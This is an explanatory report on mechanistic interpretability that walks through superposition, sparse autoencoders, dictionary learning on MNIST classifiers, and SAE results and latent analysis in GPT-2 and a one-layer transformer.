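# Extending feature decomposition from MNIST classifiers to GPT-2, Whisper and AudioLM

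## The four networks and the idea of decomposing them into features

Feature decomposition is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation it carries out. A network turns its input into an output through a series of long vectors. Training sets the weights that produce these vectors, so no engineer chooses what their numbers represent. Feature decomposition rewrites one of the vectors as a sum of a few parts, in the hope that a person can understand each part on its own. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) compare the field's work to reverse engineering an engine by taking it apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. The last two steps are of little use if the network is divided in the wrong places.

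Researchers first tested the current form of feature decomposition on synthetic data and small networks, then applied it to large language models, and later to speech and other sound. The four networks in this report follow that order: an MNIST classifier, GPT-2, Whisper and AudioLM.

### What goes in and what comes out

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and classifying them is a standard first exercise in machine learning. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier takes in 784 brightness values and outputs ten scores, one per digit. In a fully connected classifier, every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. A layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting vector is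 the layer's activation, and each entry is the output of one neuron. The whole image enters at once, so each layer has one activation per image.

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and at each token it gives a probability for every token that could come next. Each position in the text holds one token, and the model handles up to 1,024 positions at a time. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and a width of 768, meaning that 768 numbers represent each position. It gives the model's size as 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million.

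GPT-2 is a transformer that keeps a running vector of 768 numbers for each position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice, first through an attention block and then through an MLP layer. The attention block brings in information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. In GPT-2, no position receives information from later text. The MLP layer works on each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinearity acts on each of these, and a second matrix brings the result back to 768. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the MLP layer's neurons. Because the blocks only add to the stream, the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the contributions up to that point.

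Whisper, also from OpenAI, is a transformer that transcribes speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts, collected from the internet. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a spectrogram of 30 seconds of sound and represents it as 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. The decoder generates the transcript token by token, much as GPT-2 would, except that each of its layers has an extra attention block that draws on the encoder's output. *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) describes the encoder's attention as bidirectional, so the vector for one moment can reflect sounds that come after it. Whisper comes in several sizes. In the "small" version, the encoder and decoder each have 12 layers and a width of 768, the same as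 GPT-2 small, which makes the two models convenient to compare.

Google's AudioLM can continue three seconds of speech from an unfamiliar speaker in the same voice with new words, and it can also continue a piano recording. *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier et al., 2022) treats audio generation as language modelling. Separate networks convert the waveform into 25 semantic tokens per second, which mainly carry linguistic content and long-range structure, and 600 acoustic tokens per second, which carry the voice and fine detail. Three transformers, each with 12 layers and a width of 1,024, then predict tokens in stages, and a neural codec turns the acoustic tokens back into sound. A position is again one token. A semantic token covers 40 milliseconds, while an acoustic token is one of twelve successive refinements of a single 20-millisecond frame.

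What counts as a position differs greatly between the text and audio models. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says about 75 words in half a minute, or roughly 100 GPT-2 tokens. The same half minute becomes 1,500 positions in Whisper's encoder, and 750 semantic and 18,000 acoustic tokens in AudioLM's scheme. Most measurements of feature decomposition are averages per position, so figures from text and audio models do not describe equal amounts of content.

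### Why neurons are poor units

The obvious way to decompose a network is into individual neurons, which works in some cases. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, each detect one recognisable thing, such as a curve. They find such neurons rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues cite reports of the same pattern in biological brains, and note that attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, are polysemantic too.

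A polysemantic neuron is easy to mistake for one that represents a single feature if a researcher looks only at the inputs that activate it most. Those inputs may share a theme, while unrelated inputs activate the neuron more weakly. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their small networks, where a neuron often had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, and they note that this resembles what others had found in language models.

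The neuron-by-neuron approach does not work for the residual stream. A nonlinearity that acts on each entry of a vector separately gives the individual entries a special status. No such nonlinearity acts on a word embedding, the vector with which a token enters the model. One could multiply the embeddings by an invertible matrix, undo this in the weights that read them, and have exactly the same model. Much the same is true of the residual stream. Its 768 coordinates are mostly arbitrary, so any meaningful directions it contains have to be found.

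According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, giving the features directions that are almost at right angles. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Because the directions still overlap slightly, features interfere with each other. When one is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too. A network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models have information about several of them, but their names presumably appear in fewer than one token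 in a million, so a dimension reserved for one of them would almost always be unused.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, which defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues listed the lack of a satisfactory formal definition among the field's main open questions.

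### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to work by hand shows both how superposition succeeds and how it breaks. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the network has three features to represent, A, B and C. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−1/2, √3/2)  C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network records a feature by adding the feature's direction, scaled by the feature's strength, to the activation. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the same direction and applying a ReLU.

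If only A is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with A, B and C are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0. This recovers the strengths of all three features exactly from a two-dimensional activation.

When A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation is (1/2, √3/2), and its dot products with A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The negative value counts as zero, so the reading for C is correct, but the readings for A and B are 0.5 instead of 1. Unequal strengths make the readings less accurate. With A at 2 and B at 1, the readings are 1.5 and 0, so B wrongly appears inactive. With all three at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so a later layer receives the same activation as when no feature is active.

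This does less harm when features are rarely active together, which is why sparsity makes the arrangement worthwhile. If each of the three features is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on only about 5 per cent of the inputs where any is active. If each is active on half of inputs, the figure is 57 per cent.

Some of the error comes from the crude way the features are read rather than from how they are stored. Any point in the plane other than the centre lies on one of the three directions or between two neighbouring ones, so if at most two features are active, one can solve for both strengths exactly. A single dot product followed by a ReLU cannot do that here, because the correct formula for A depends on whether B or C is also active. If all three can be active, no method can recover the strengths exactly, because raising all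 three by the same amount does not change the activation.

Nobody has to impose the 120-degree arrangement, because training finds it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a vector x of features into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network represents one feature. In the data, a feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss weights some features more heavily than others. Without the ReLU, the network represents as many of the most important features as it has dimensions and drops the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are dense. As they become sparser, it starts to represent more features than it has dimensions, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions, then in triangles, tetrahedra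 and pentagons. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle.

The ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active, as with A above, but it doesn't remove positive interference. Five features in a pentagon sit 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. The networks learned a slightly negative bias b, which lowers this reading enough for the ReLU to remove it. In a further experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of more than 40 sparse features, so superposition can support calculation as well as storage.

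These networks show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not how much of it GPT-2 or Whisper contains. The experimenters chose the sparsity themselves, and they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition and polysemantic neurons would carry over, but that the neat geometry might not.

### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues described two basic remedies for superposition, and allowed for mixtures of them. One is to build networks without superposition, which would probably reduce performance. The other is to take an ordinary network and find the feature directions afterwards, which is a dictionary learning problem. Older tools such as principal component analysis do not solve this problem, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

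The tool that caught on is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested a very plain version at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and described it in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. For an activation x, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)  x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E and bias b produce the vector f, which has one entry per latent and usually many more entries than x. The decoder matrix D holds one direction per latent, and x̂, the reconstruction, is the sum of these directions weighted by f, plus a second bias c (which the Conjecture version left out). Training minimises

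‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared error term favors accurate reconstruction, the L1 penalty pushes the latents to be small and therefore mostly zero, and the coefficient λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D to match. E need not be the transpose of D, so an SAE can learn reading directions that differ from its writing directions, and the bias b lets it suppress the small false readings that interference causes. The encoder is still only one matrix and one ReLU, so it has the same limits as the hand-worked reading above.

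The L1 penalty pulls every active latent below its proper value, even when the SAE has found the right direction. A reader of the Conjecture report illustrated this with an SAE that has a single latent and must reproduce the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the size of the answer, the best answer is 1.5. Later designs avoid this by fixing the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents at each position and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest across a whole batch, so k holds only on average and a complicated position can use more latents than a simple one.

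Researchers judge an SAE first by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one position. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than answering with the average every time.

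L0 and explained variance need to be read together, and even then they can mislead. For a 768-dimensional activation, an SAE could devote two latents to each coordinate, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. With these 1,536 latents, it would reconstruct every activation perfectly at an L0 of about 768 without finding anything. At the opposite extreme, Sharkey and colleagues observe that an ever larger and sparser dictionary ends up with one latent per data point. Its L0 would be 1 and its explained variance close to 1 on the training data, but it would only be a list of the inputs. Useful dictionaries lie between these extremes, and the two metrics alone are not enough to identify them.

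### Recovering features that someone planted

Testing the method directly requires data whose true features are known, so the Conjecture team made some. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, twice as many as could be mutually perpendicular, and built each synthetic activation by adding up about five of them at random strengths. To make the data more realistic, they made some features much more common than others and certain features likely to appear together. Then they trained SAEs on the sums alone.

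The score is the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any decoder direction, averaged over the true directions. A score of 1 means that the SAE has found every planted feature. The SAEs scored close to 1 with penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. Recovery stayed almost complete for dictionaries with one to eight times as many entries as there were true features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties.

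This result was not obvious, because the loss does not include the true directions. The team had thought it plausible that an SAE would settle on other directions that reconstructed the data equally well. Something like that did happen when the penalty was too small, with good reconstruction but poor recovery. Good reconstruction therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the right features, even when right features certainly exist.

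Nobody can compute the score on a real network, so the team looked for substitutes that had tracked it on the synthetic data, such as the point at which surplus latents permanently stop activating, or how closely the directions learned by dictionaries of different sizes match. They then trained SAEs on MLP activations from a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, where these measures no longer gave a consistent picture. In the layer they took as typical, even the largest dictionaries had no permanently inactive latents, which might have meant more than 100,000 features in a model of width 256. Dictionaries of different sizes had also often learned quite different directions.

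Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected these SAEs were undertrained, and that he regretted publishing the 100,000 figure because readers had taken it more seriously than its many caveats allowed. Longer training can fix undertraining, but the team also listed more fundamental explanations. Real activations may contain noise that no dictionary can capture, or a feature may correspond to a spread of directions rather than one fixed direction.

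If that last possibility is right, the synthetic test could not have revealed it, because the team built the test data as sparse sums of fixed directions. The experiment shows that a simple SAE can find the directions when activations have this form. It does not show whether activations in GPT-2 or Whisper have this form, and an SAE trained on them will produce a dictionary either way. The synthetic activations also came from a random number generator, and no later layer used them, so the test could not distinguish directions that a network computes with from directions that merely describe its activations well. One reader suggested training a model to compute in superposition and decoding that instead. The Conjecture team proposed trying a transformer trained on a simple algorithmic task, which should have fewer features to find and less superposition to undo.

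## What dictionary learning found in an MNIST classifier

The simplest MNIST classifier has no hidden layer. It gives each digit d one weight per pixel p and adds up the weighted brightness values to get a score for the digit, called a logit:

z(d) = Σₚ w(d, p) · x(p) + b(d)

A softmax function then converts the ten logits into probabilities. A digit's 784 weights, arranged in a 28 × 28 grid, form a map of which pixels count for or against the digit. In the map for 0, for example, ink in the middle counts against the digit because a 0 has a hole there. A pixel's contribution to the sum does not depend on any other pixel, so the ten maps and ten biases describe the network completely.

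Each digit has a single map, which has to suit every way of writing that digit. Some people put a bar through a 7 and others don't, so the map for 7 is a compromise. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained a classifier of this kind on raw pixels, and it got 7.20 per cent of test images wrong. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 1.60 per cent wrong.

With a hidden layer, the calculation becomes

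h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)  z = W₂h + b₂

The computation is still easy to follow for any single image, because the neurons at zero drop out and the rest of the network is linear. Multiplying the remaining weights together gives ten pixel maps for that image. But another image switches on a different set of neurons, which gives different maps. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ possible on-off patterns, far too many to inspect. Explaining the network therefore requires a description of the hidden layer that holds across images.

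The neurons in an MNIST classifier do not obviously correspond to interpretable features. The maths education site 3Blue1Brown built a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, hoping that the first would detect short edges and the second would combine them into loops and longer strokes. *Analyzing our neural network* reports that the trained network classifies about 96 per cent of new images correctly, but the weights into its first hidden layer look "almost random", with a few loose blobs. The network also confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5.

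### Whole digits, no strokes

Anthropic's interpretability team began its dictionary learning work on small MNIST classifiers because it expected them to be easier than transformers. MNIST does have advantages. A person can see an entire input at a glance, whereas a GPT-2 activation can depend on hundreds of earlier tokens. Ten numbers describe a latent's direct effect on the classifier's outputs, compared with 50,257 for GPT-2. A researcher can also check a latent against every training image, including those that activate it only weakly, because running all 60,000 through a 64-neuron layer produces only 3.84 million numbers, or about 15 megabytes. No one could listen to all of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio.

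The team described the results in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024). They asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and they reported no accuracies, dictionary sizes or error values. The networks were fully connected ReLU classifiers with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The team applied several dictionary-learning algorithms to the networks' activations, with many settings for each algorithm.

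The resulting latents often looked interpretable, and each corresponded clearly to one digit. Several latents often shared a digit, each responding to a slightly different way of drawing it. This suggested that the networks worked by template matching, comparing the image with typical 0s, typical 1s and so on. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the output weights W₂ gives its effect on each of the ten logits. These effects also fitted template matching, since a latent for 0 raised the probability of 0.

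The team saw no features for parts of digits, such as edges, lines, or loops in different positions. It had thought it might find such parts, which a network could combine in many ways.

### Why templates would fit in a small layer

Such a network could plausibly learn templates. A classifier without a hidden layer has one general template per digit, and having several per digit is a natural improvement. Templates also suit superposition very well, because each image shows only one digit drawn in one way. If the network has 50 templates and exactly one matches each image, each template is inactive on 98 per cent of images on average, and no two are active together, so they don't interfere with each other.

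Two dimensions are enough for 50 features that never occur together, although they cannot hold even three features that may all be active at once. If 50 directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, 7.2 degrees apart, and the activation is the direction of whichever template matches, its dot product with the correct direction is 1, and with either neighbour it is cos 7.2°, or about 0.992. A bias of −0.992 followed by a ReLU leaves about 0.008 for the correct template and zero for the other 49, and later weights can scale up this value. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) note in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that with unlimited numerical precision a toy network can memorise any number of mutually perpendicular training examples in this way.

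Real handwriting is less tidy, so an image may partly match several templates. A hurried 4, for example, can look like a 9. A small amount of noise would erase a margin of 0.008, but a layer with 16 to 64 dimensions has far more room to separate templates than a circle does.

### The missing elbow

If a network used a fixed number of templates, say 50, the reconstruction error should fall steeply as the dictionary grows towards 50 latents and then level off, because there would be no templates left for additional latents to represent. A graph of error against dictionary size would therefore have an elbow. Anthropic varied the number of latents and the sparsity but found no elbow. Getting a low error required either a dictionary comparable in size to the dataset or many active latents on each image.

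Neither is encouraging, because a dictionary that large can simply list the training images, and one with that many active latents can copy the layer's neurons.

The network could still be using templates despite the missing elbow. Handwriting varies continuously in slant, width and thickness. If the templates vary in the same way, there is no fixed number of them to find, and a larger dictionary will always fit a little better. The result is evidence against a short list of distinct templates, which would have been the easiest outcome to confirm.

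### Templates or clusters of similar images

Anthropic's main doubt was whether the latents were features of the network or just clusters of similar images, which exist in MNIST whether or not a network uses them. The k-means algorithm sorts data into k groups and represents each group by its average. Applied to the activations of an MNIST classifier, it would probably put upright sevens in one group and slanted sevens in another, and each average would look like a template.

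Anthropic considered the matching effects on the logits the most compelling evidence that the latents were real, but clusters would mostly pass this test too. The logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer's activation, so a cluster's average activation produces the average of its images' logits. If the network classifies every image in the cluster as 0, that average is highest for 0. The match is not quite guaranteed for a latent, because multiplying its direction by W₂ leaves out the biases, but any accurate classifier should show roughly the same pattern. The test can therefore rule out latents unrelated to the network's answer, but it cannot distinguish a template from a cluster.

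Dictionary learning can also produce whole digits without any classifier. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs directly on MNIST images, with 1,000 latents and about ten active per image. The SAE with an ordinary ReLU learned latents that resembled full digits, while the TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs learned pen strokes (JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero). Another design, MP-SAE, chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. Its most frequently used latents were strokes, but those with the highest average activation were clean, idealised digits. It tended to choose these digits first and then refine them with strokes.

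The number of active latents also affects which features are learned. Makhzani and Frey, who also worked on MNIST pixels, found very local features with 100 active units and longer strokes with 40. With ten, the features were too global to divide a digit into parts. They also observed that when few units may be active, training begins by assigning units to groups of similar images, much like k-means. Costa and colleagues' TopK SAE, however, learned strokes with ten active latents. The two designs differ (Makhzani and Frey use the same weights for encoding and decoding), and neither paper explains the different results.

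The L1 penalty may partly explain why an ordinary SAE tends to learn latents for whole digits. Suppose a layer represents three strokes in perpendicular directions, and the strokes always appear together at strength 1. Three separate latents incur a penalty of 3. One latent pointing along the sum of the three directions reconstructs the activation equally well at strength √3, for a penalty of about 1.73. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging the latents can still help, because it frees two of the k places to reconstruct the rest of the activation. The strokes of a digit tend to appear together, so a network could represent strokes while an SAE learns digits. Something similar happens in image classifiers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that a probe will find a "dog detector" in a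 layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well.

Anthropic found only templates with every algorithm it tried, so a particular penalty is less likely to be the cause. But the note does not name the algorithms, and it reports no comparison with raw pixels or with an untrained network, which is one of the general tests of whether latents are real.

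Another measurement on MNIST shows that a pattern can look learned but be present before training, which is why an untrained network is a useful comparison. Olah had proposed a score for how far a classifier has memorised a given image. The score is high if some direction in activation space picks out that image's activation and few others. Marius Hobbhahn, in *More findings on maximal data dimension*, reproduced Olah's pattern, in which a few images seemed to be memorised and most seemed to share features. He then computed the scores at different stages of training. The curve of scores barely changed, and even the randomly initialised network ranked the images in much the same order. Hobbhahn had no good explanation and thought the score might be at fault.

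The latents may also be clusters that the network really uses. Henighan and colleagues trained toy networks to compress 10,000 sparse features into two dimensions, using training sets of different sizes. With up to about 700 examples, the networks arranged the examples in a regular polygon and did not represent the features. From about 5,000 examples onwards, they represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely left out the rest. In between, the arrangement was messy. If an MNIST classifier stores groups of similar images in a comparable way, a latent for slanted sevens describes both the data and the network. Reconstruction error cannot show this, because it does not test whether later weights treat the group as a unit.

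### Superposition, or nothing clean to find

Anthropic offered two explanations for why small MNIST networks had been so hard to understand. One was that their features might be in superposition, so a better decomposition method should eventually recover them. The other was that small models might be "pathological" and lack "crisp abstractions", so no method would find a clean set of features.

The second idea has some support, because researchers have had more success with a much larger network. They have reverse-engineered parts of InceptionV1, the image classifier with individual curve-detecting neurons. InceptionV1 is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Olah describes families of features in vision models whose members differ only in something simple, such as orientation, scale or hue, and the weights between them follow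 the same organisation. No one has found comparable order in a 64-neuron MNIST classifier.

Architecture could account for much of this contrast, especially the absence of strokes. A convolutional network that learns to detect an edge in one place can detect it everywhere, while a fully connected network has to learn it separately for each position. As 3Blue1Brown observes, a fully connected network's training does not use the fact that some pixels are next to each other. The network would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. MNIST digits are also centred and similar in size, so the network can use whole-digit templates and does not need to handle parts in different places. Anthropic expected a convolutional network trained on MNIST to have edges and lines in its early layers.

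Overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, is another possible explanation. In *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors wrote that there is evidence that more overfit networks are harder to understand. They suggested this may be why models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are more interpretable than MNIST models. InceptionV1 differs from Anthropic's classifiers in architecture, size and training data, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences matters.

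### Later attempts

The closest thing to an explanation of an ordinary ReLU network on MNIST does not use sparse dictionaries. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, were concerned that no one knows how far SAEs learn features of the model rather than of the data. They took a classifier with one hidden layer and looked for the polynomial in the pixel values that best matched its outputs. A linear polynomial gives ten pixel maps, as in a network without a hidden layer. A quadratic one adds 307,720 weights per digit, one for every pair of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself.

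The quadratic approximation explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial images drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the MNIST digits. Between about 500 and 1,000 training steps, the linear approximation began to get much worse while the quadratic one stayed about as good, so the network had apparently started to use relationships between pixels.

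The linear approximation uses only ten directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Belrose and Rigg removed these directions from the test images one after another. The real ReLU network's accuracy was below 50 per cent after four removals and close to chance after all ten, although a person could still read the digits. The network's accuracy fell along with the approximation's, even though only the approximation was bound to fail once all ten directions were gone.

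This is strong evidence about which parts of an image the network relies on, but it reveals little about how the computation is divided among the hidden neurons. The explanation is also long, with over 300,000 pair weights per digit, even if the main patterns among them look like digits. The quadratic description is only an approximation for a ReLU network. It would be exact for a bilinear network, like those Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained on MNIST in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

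Other work changes the network or the task. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) treats neurons in LeNet, a classic convolutional network, as reasons for or against each digit, and intervenes on 20 of them at a time to try to flip the prediction. This assigns roles to neurons without explaining how the earlier layers produce their activations. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn went further in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. They studied a convolutional network that sorted MNIST images into two classes, worked out the secret, artificial rule behind the labels, and had their answer confirmed. Some ReLU layers can be explained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, with a formal proof, how one computes sums that wrap around like hours on a clock, but that task has an exact formula to look for, unlike recognising handwritten digits.

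In January 2024, Anthropic knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks with a hidden layer classify MNIST digits. None of these studies provides one for an ordinary ReLU classifier with ten classes. The team had already moved on to language models, where it again found interpretable latents but had no clear evidence that they were the model's true features or that it had found all of them.

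## Sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 and other transformers

An SAE uses the same equations for GPT-2 as for an MNIST classifier, but the two models differ in their inputs, architecture and outputs. GPT-2 reads discrete tokens instead of pixel brightnesses, and its attention blocks carry information from earlier tokens into each activation. It has 12 layers, while Anthropic's classifiers had at most three, and a latent can affect 50,257 outputs instead of ten. The founding experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly used models that were small for the time.

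Anthropic's team had also tried to avoid superposition by training transformers with sparse neurons in the first place. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains why they gave up on this approach. Even with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons remained polysemantic, because this can lower the loss on next-token prediction. Suppose a single neuron that is either on or off has to represent four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. An SAE minimises squared error instead,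 which need not favour polysemantic neurons.

The team also tried stronger dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred the SAE, partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access. Each of the network's layers has little more than a matrix and a nonlinearity to extract features with.

### One activation per token

To train the SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom ran GPT-2 small on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages built to resemble GPT-2's training data. The model processed the text in passages of 128 tokens, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of published SAEs. GPT-2 can handle 1,024 tokens at once, so these SAEs had no training examples from far into a long passage.

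The researcher then picks a site, the point in the network from which to copy one vector per token. Bloom chose the residual stream just before each layer. An SAE there decomposes everything the model has computed about a token so far, while an SAE on the output of an MLP layer or attention block decomposes only what that layer or block adds. GPT-2 small has public SAEs at all these sites. The collection *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* covers MLP outputs and the residual stream at all 12 layers, with each SAE trained on a billion tokens, and *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes interpretable latents in the attention outputs of every layer.

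In an MNIST classifier, an activation depends only on the input image. In GPT-2, the token and its position determine the starting vector, and attention then adds information from earlier tokens. The word "can" has nearly the same starting vector in "she can swim" and "a can of beans", but its later activations differ. A latent active on "can" may be responding to the word, to the words before it, or to a combination, and finding out which requires looking at many passages.

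Bloom's 300 million vectors would take up more than 900 gigabytes per layer, compared with 15 megabytes for the MNIST layer, so he never stored them all. He kept a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, shuffled it, and refilled it from new text whenever training had used half. Without shuffling, each training batch would consist of neighbouring tokens from a few documents.

### Running GPT-2 on the reconstruction

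Each of Bloom's SAEs has 24,576 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Explained variance shows how much of the activation an SAE captures, but a small error could lie in a direction on which GPT-2 depends heavily. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction in place of the real activation, let the rest of the model run, and see how much worse it predicts text. They measure this by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-2 small's normal loss on this text is about 3.3. Half of Bloom's SAEs gave these results:

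| Residual stream before layer | L0 | Explained variance | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 97% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 50 | 94% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 92% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 91% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 93% | 3.57 |

The layer 0 vector is easy for the SAE to reconstruct because no attention block has acted yet, so the vector depends only on the token and its position. At the worst loss, 3.57, GPT-2's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token falls from about 3.7 to 2.8 per cent.

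Much of the rise in L0 from 12 to 71 could come from Bloom's use of the same L1 coefficient for every layer, rather than from later layers representing more features at once. A reader, Georg Lang, pointed out to him that a fixed coefficient favours sparsity less in later layers. Activations grow larger with depth, and doubling an activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty, so training put relatively more weight on accurate reconstruction in the later SAEs. The fall in explained variance is more striking because the later SAEs used more latents.

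Many papers convert the loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

(loss with the activation set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activation set to zero − normal loss)

Bricken and colleagues reported 79 per cent of loss recovered for the main SAE on their one-layer transformer. Google DeepMind reported about 97.5 per cent for one on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. These percentages are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. Setting GPT-2 XL's residual stream to zero removes everything the model has computed so far and raises its loss from 2.88 to more than 10, so the SAE gets a high percentage even though it raises the loss to 3.06. Setting the one-layer model's MLP activations to zero does far less harm, because the token's own vector and the attention block's output remain.

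### Reading a latent

Next, researchers run more text through the model and the SAE to find out what a latent responds to, and collect the passages on which it is most active. A dashboard shows these passages, others with weaker activations, and the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. Bloom's examples include a layer 2 latent that promotes the first names of presidents, another for the letter "c" where the tokeniser has split it from the rest of a word, a layer 5 latent for thanks and apologies, and a layer 10 latent for violence and conflict.

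As with MNIST, a latent's effect on the outputs is calculated from its decoder direction. Multiplying this direction, which has 768 numbers, by the matrix that turns GPT-2's final vector into logits gives one number per token in the vocabulary. These are too many to read, so the dashboard shows only the tokens with the highest and lowest values. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* also describes the whole distribution by its standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. A latent that promotes a small group of tokens, such as presidents' first names, should have most of its values near the middle and a few that are much higher.

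This calculation captures a latent's whole effect in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier, but in layer 2 of GPT-2 it captures only the direct effect on the output and omits any effect through later attention blocks and MLP layers. The dashboard may therefore list meaningless tokens for a latent that acts mainly through those later layers. *Query Lens*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, adds these indirect effects, along with the inputs that the encoder picks out. It produced coherent token lists for latents that the direct calculation had left uninterpretable.

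### A latent for Arabic script

The most detailed early study of individual latents, by Bricken and colleagues, used a one-layer transformer with one attention block and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Because no later layers followed the MLP, a latent's effects on the logits were approximately linear. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they concentrated on one with 4,096.

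One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. The team could check this on every token because Arabic characters occupy known Unicode blocks. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. The latter share rises from 25 per cent where the latent is barely active to 98 per cent where its activation exceeds 5.

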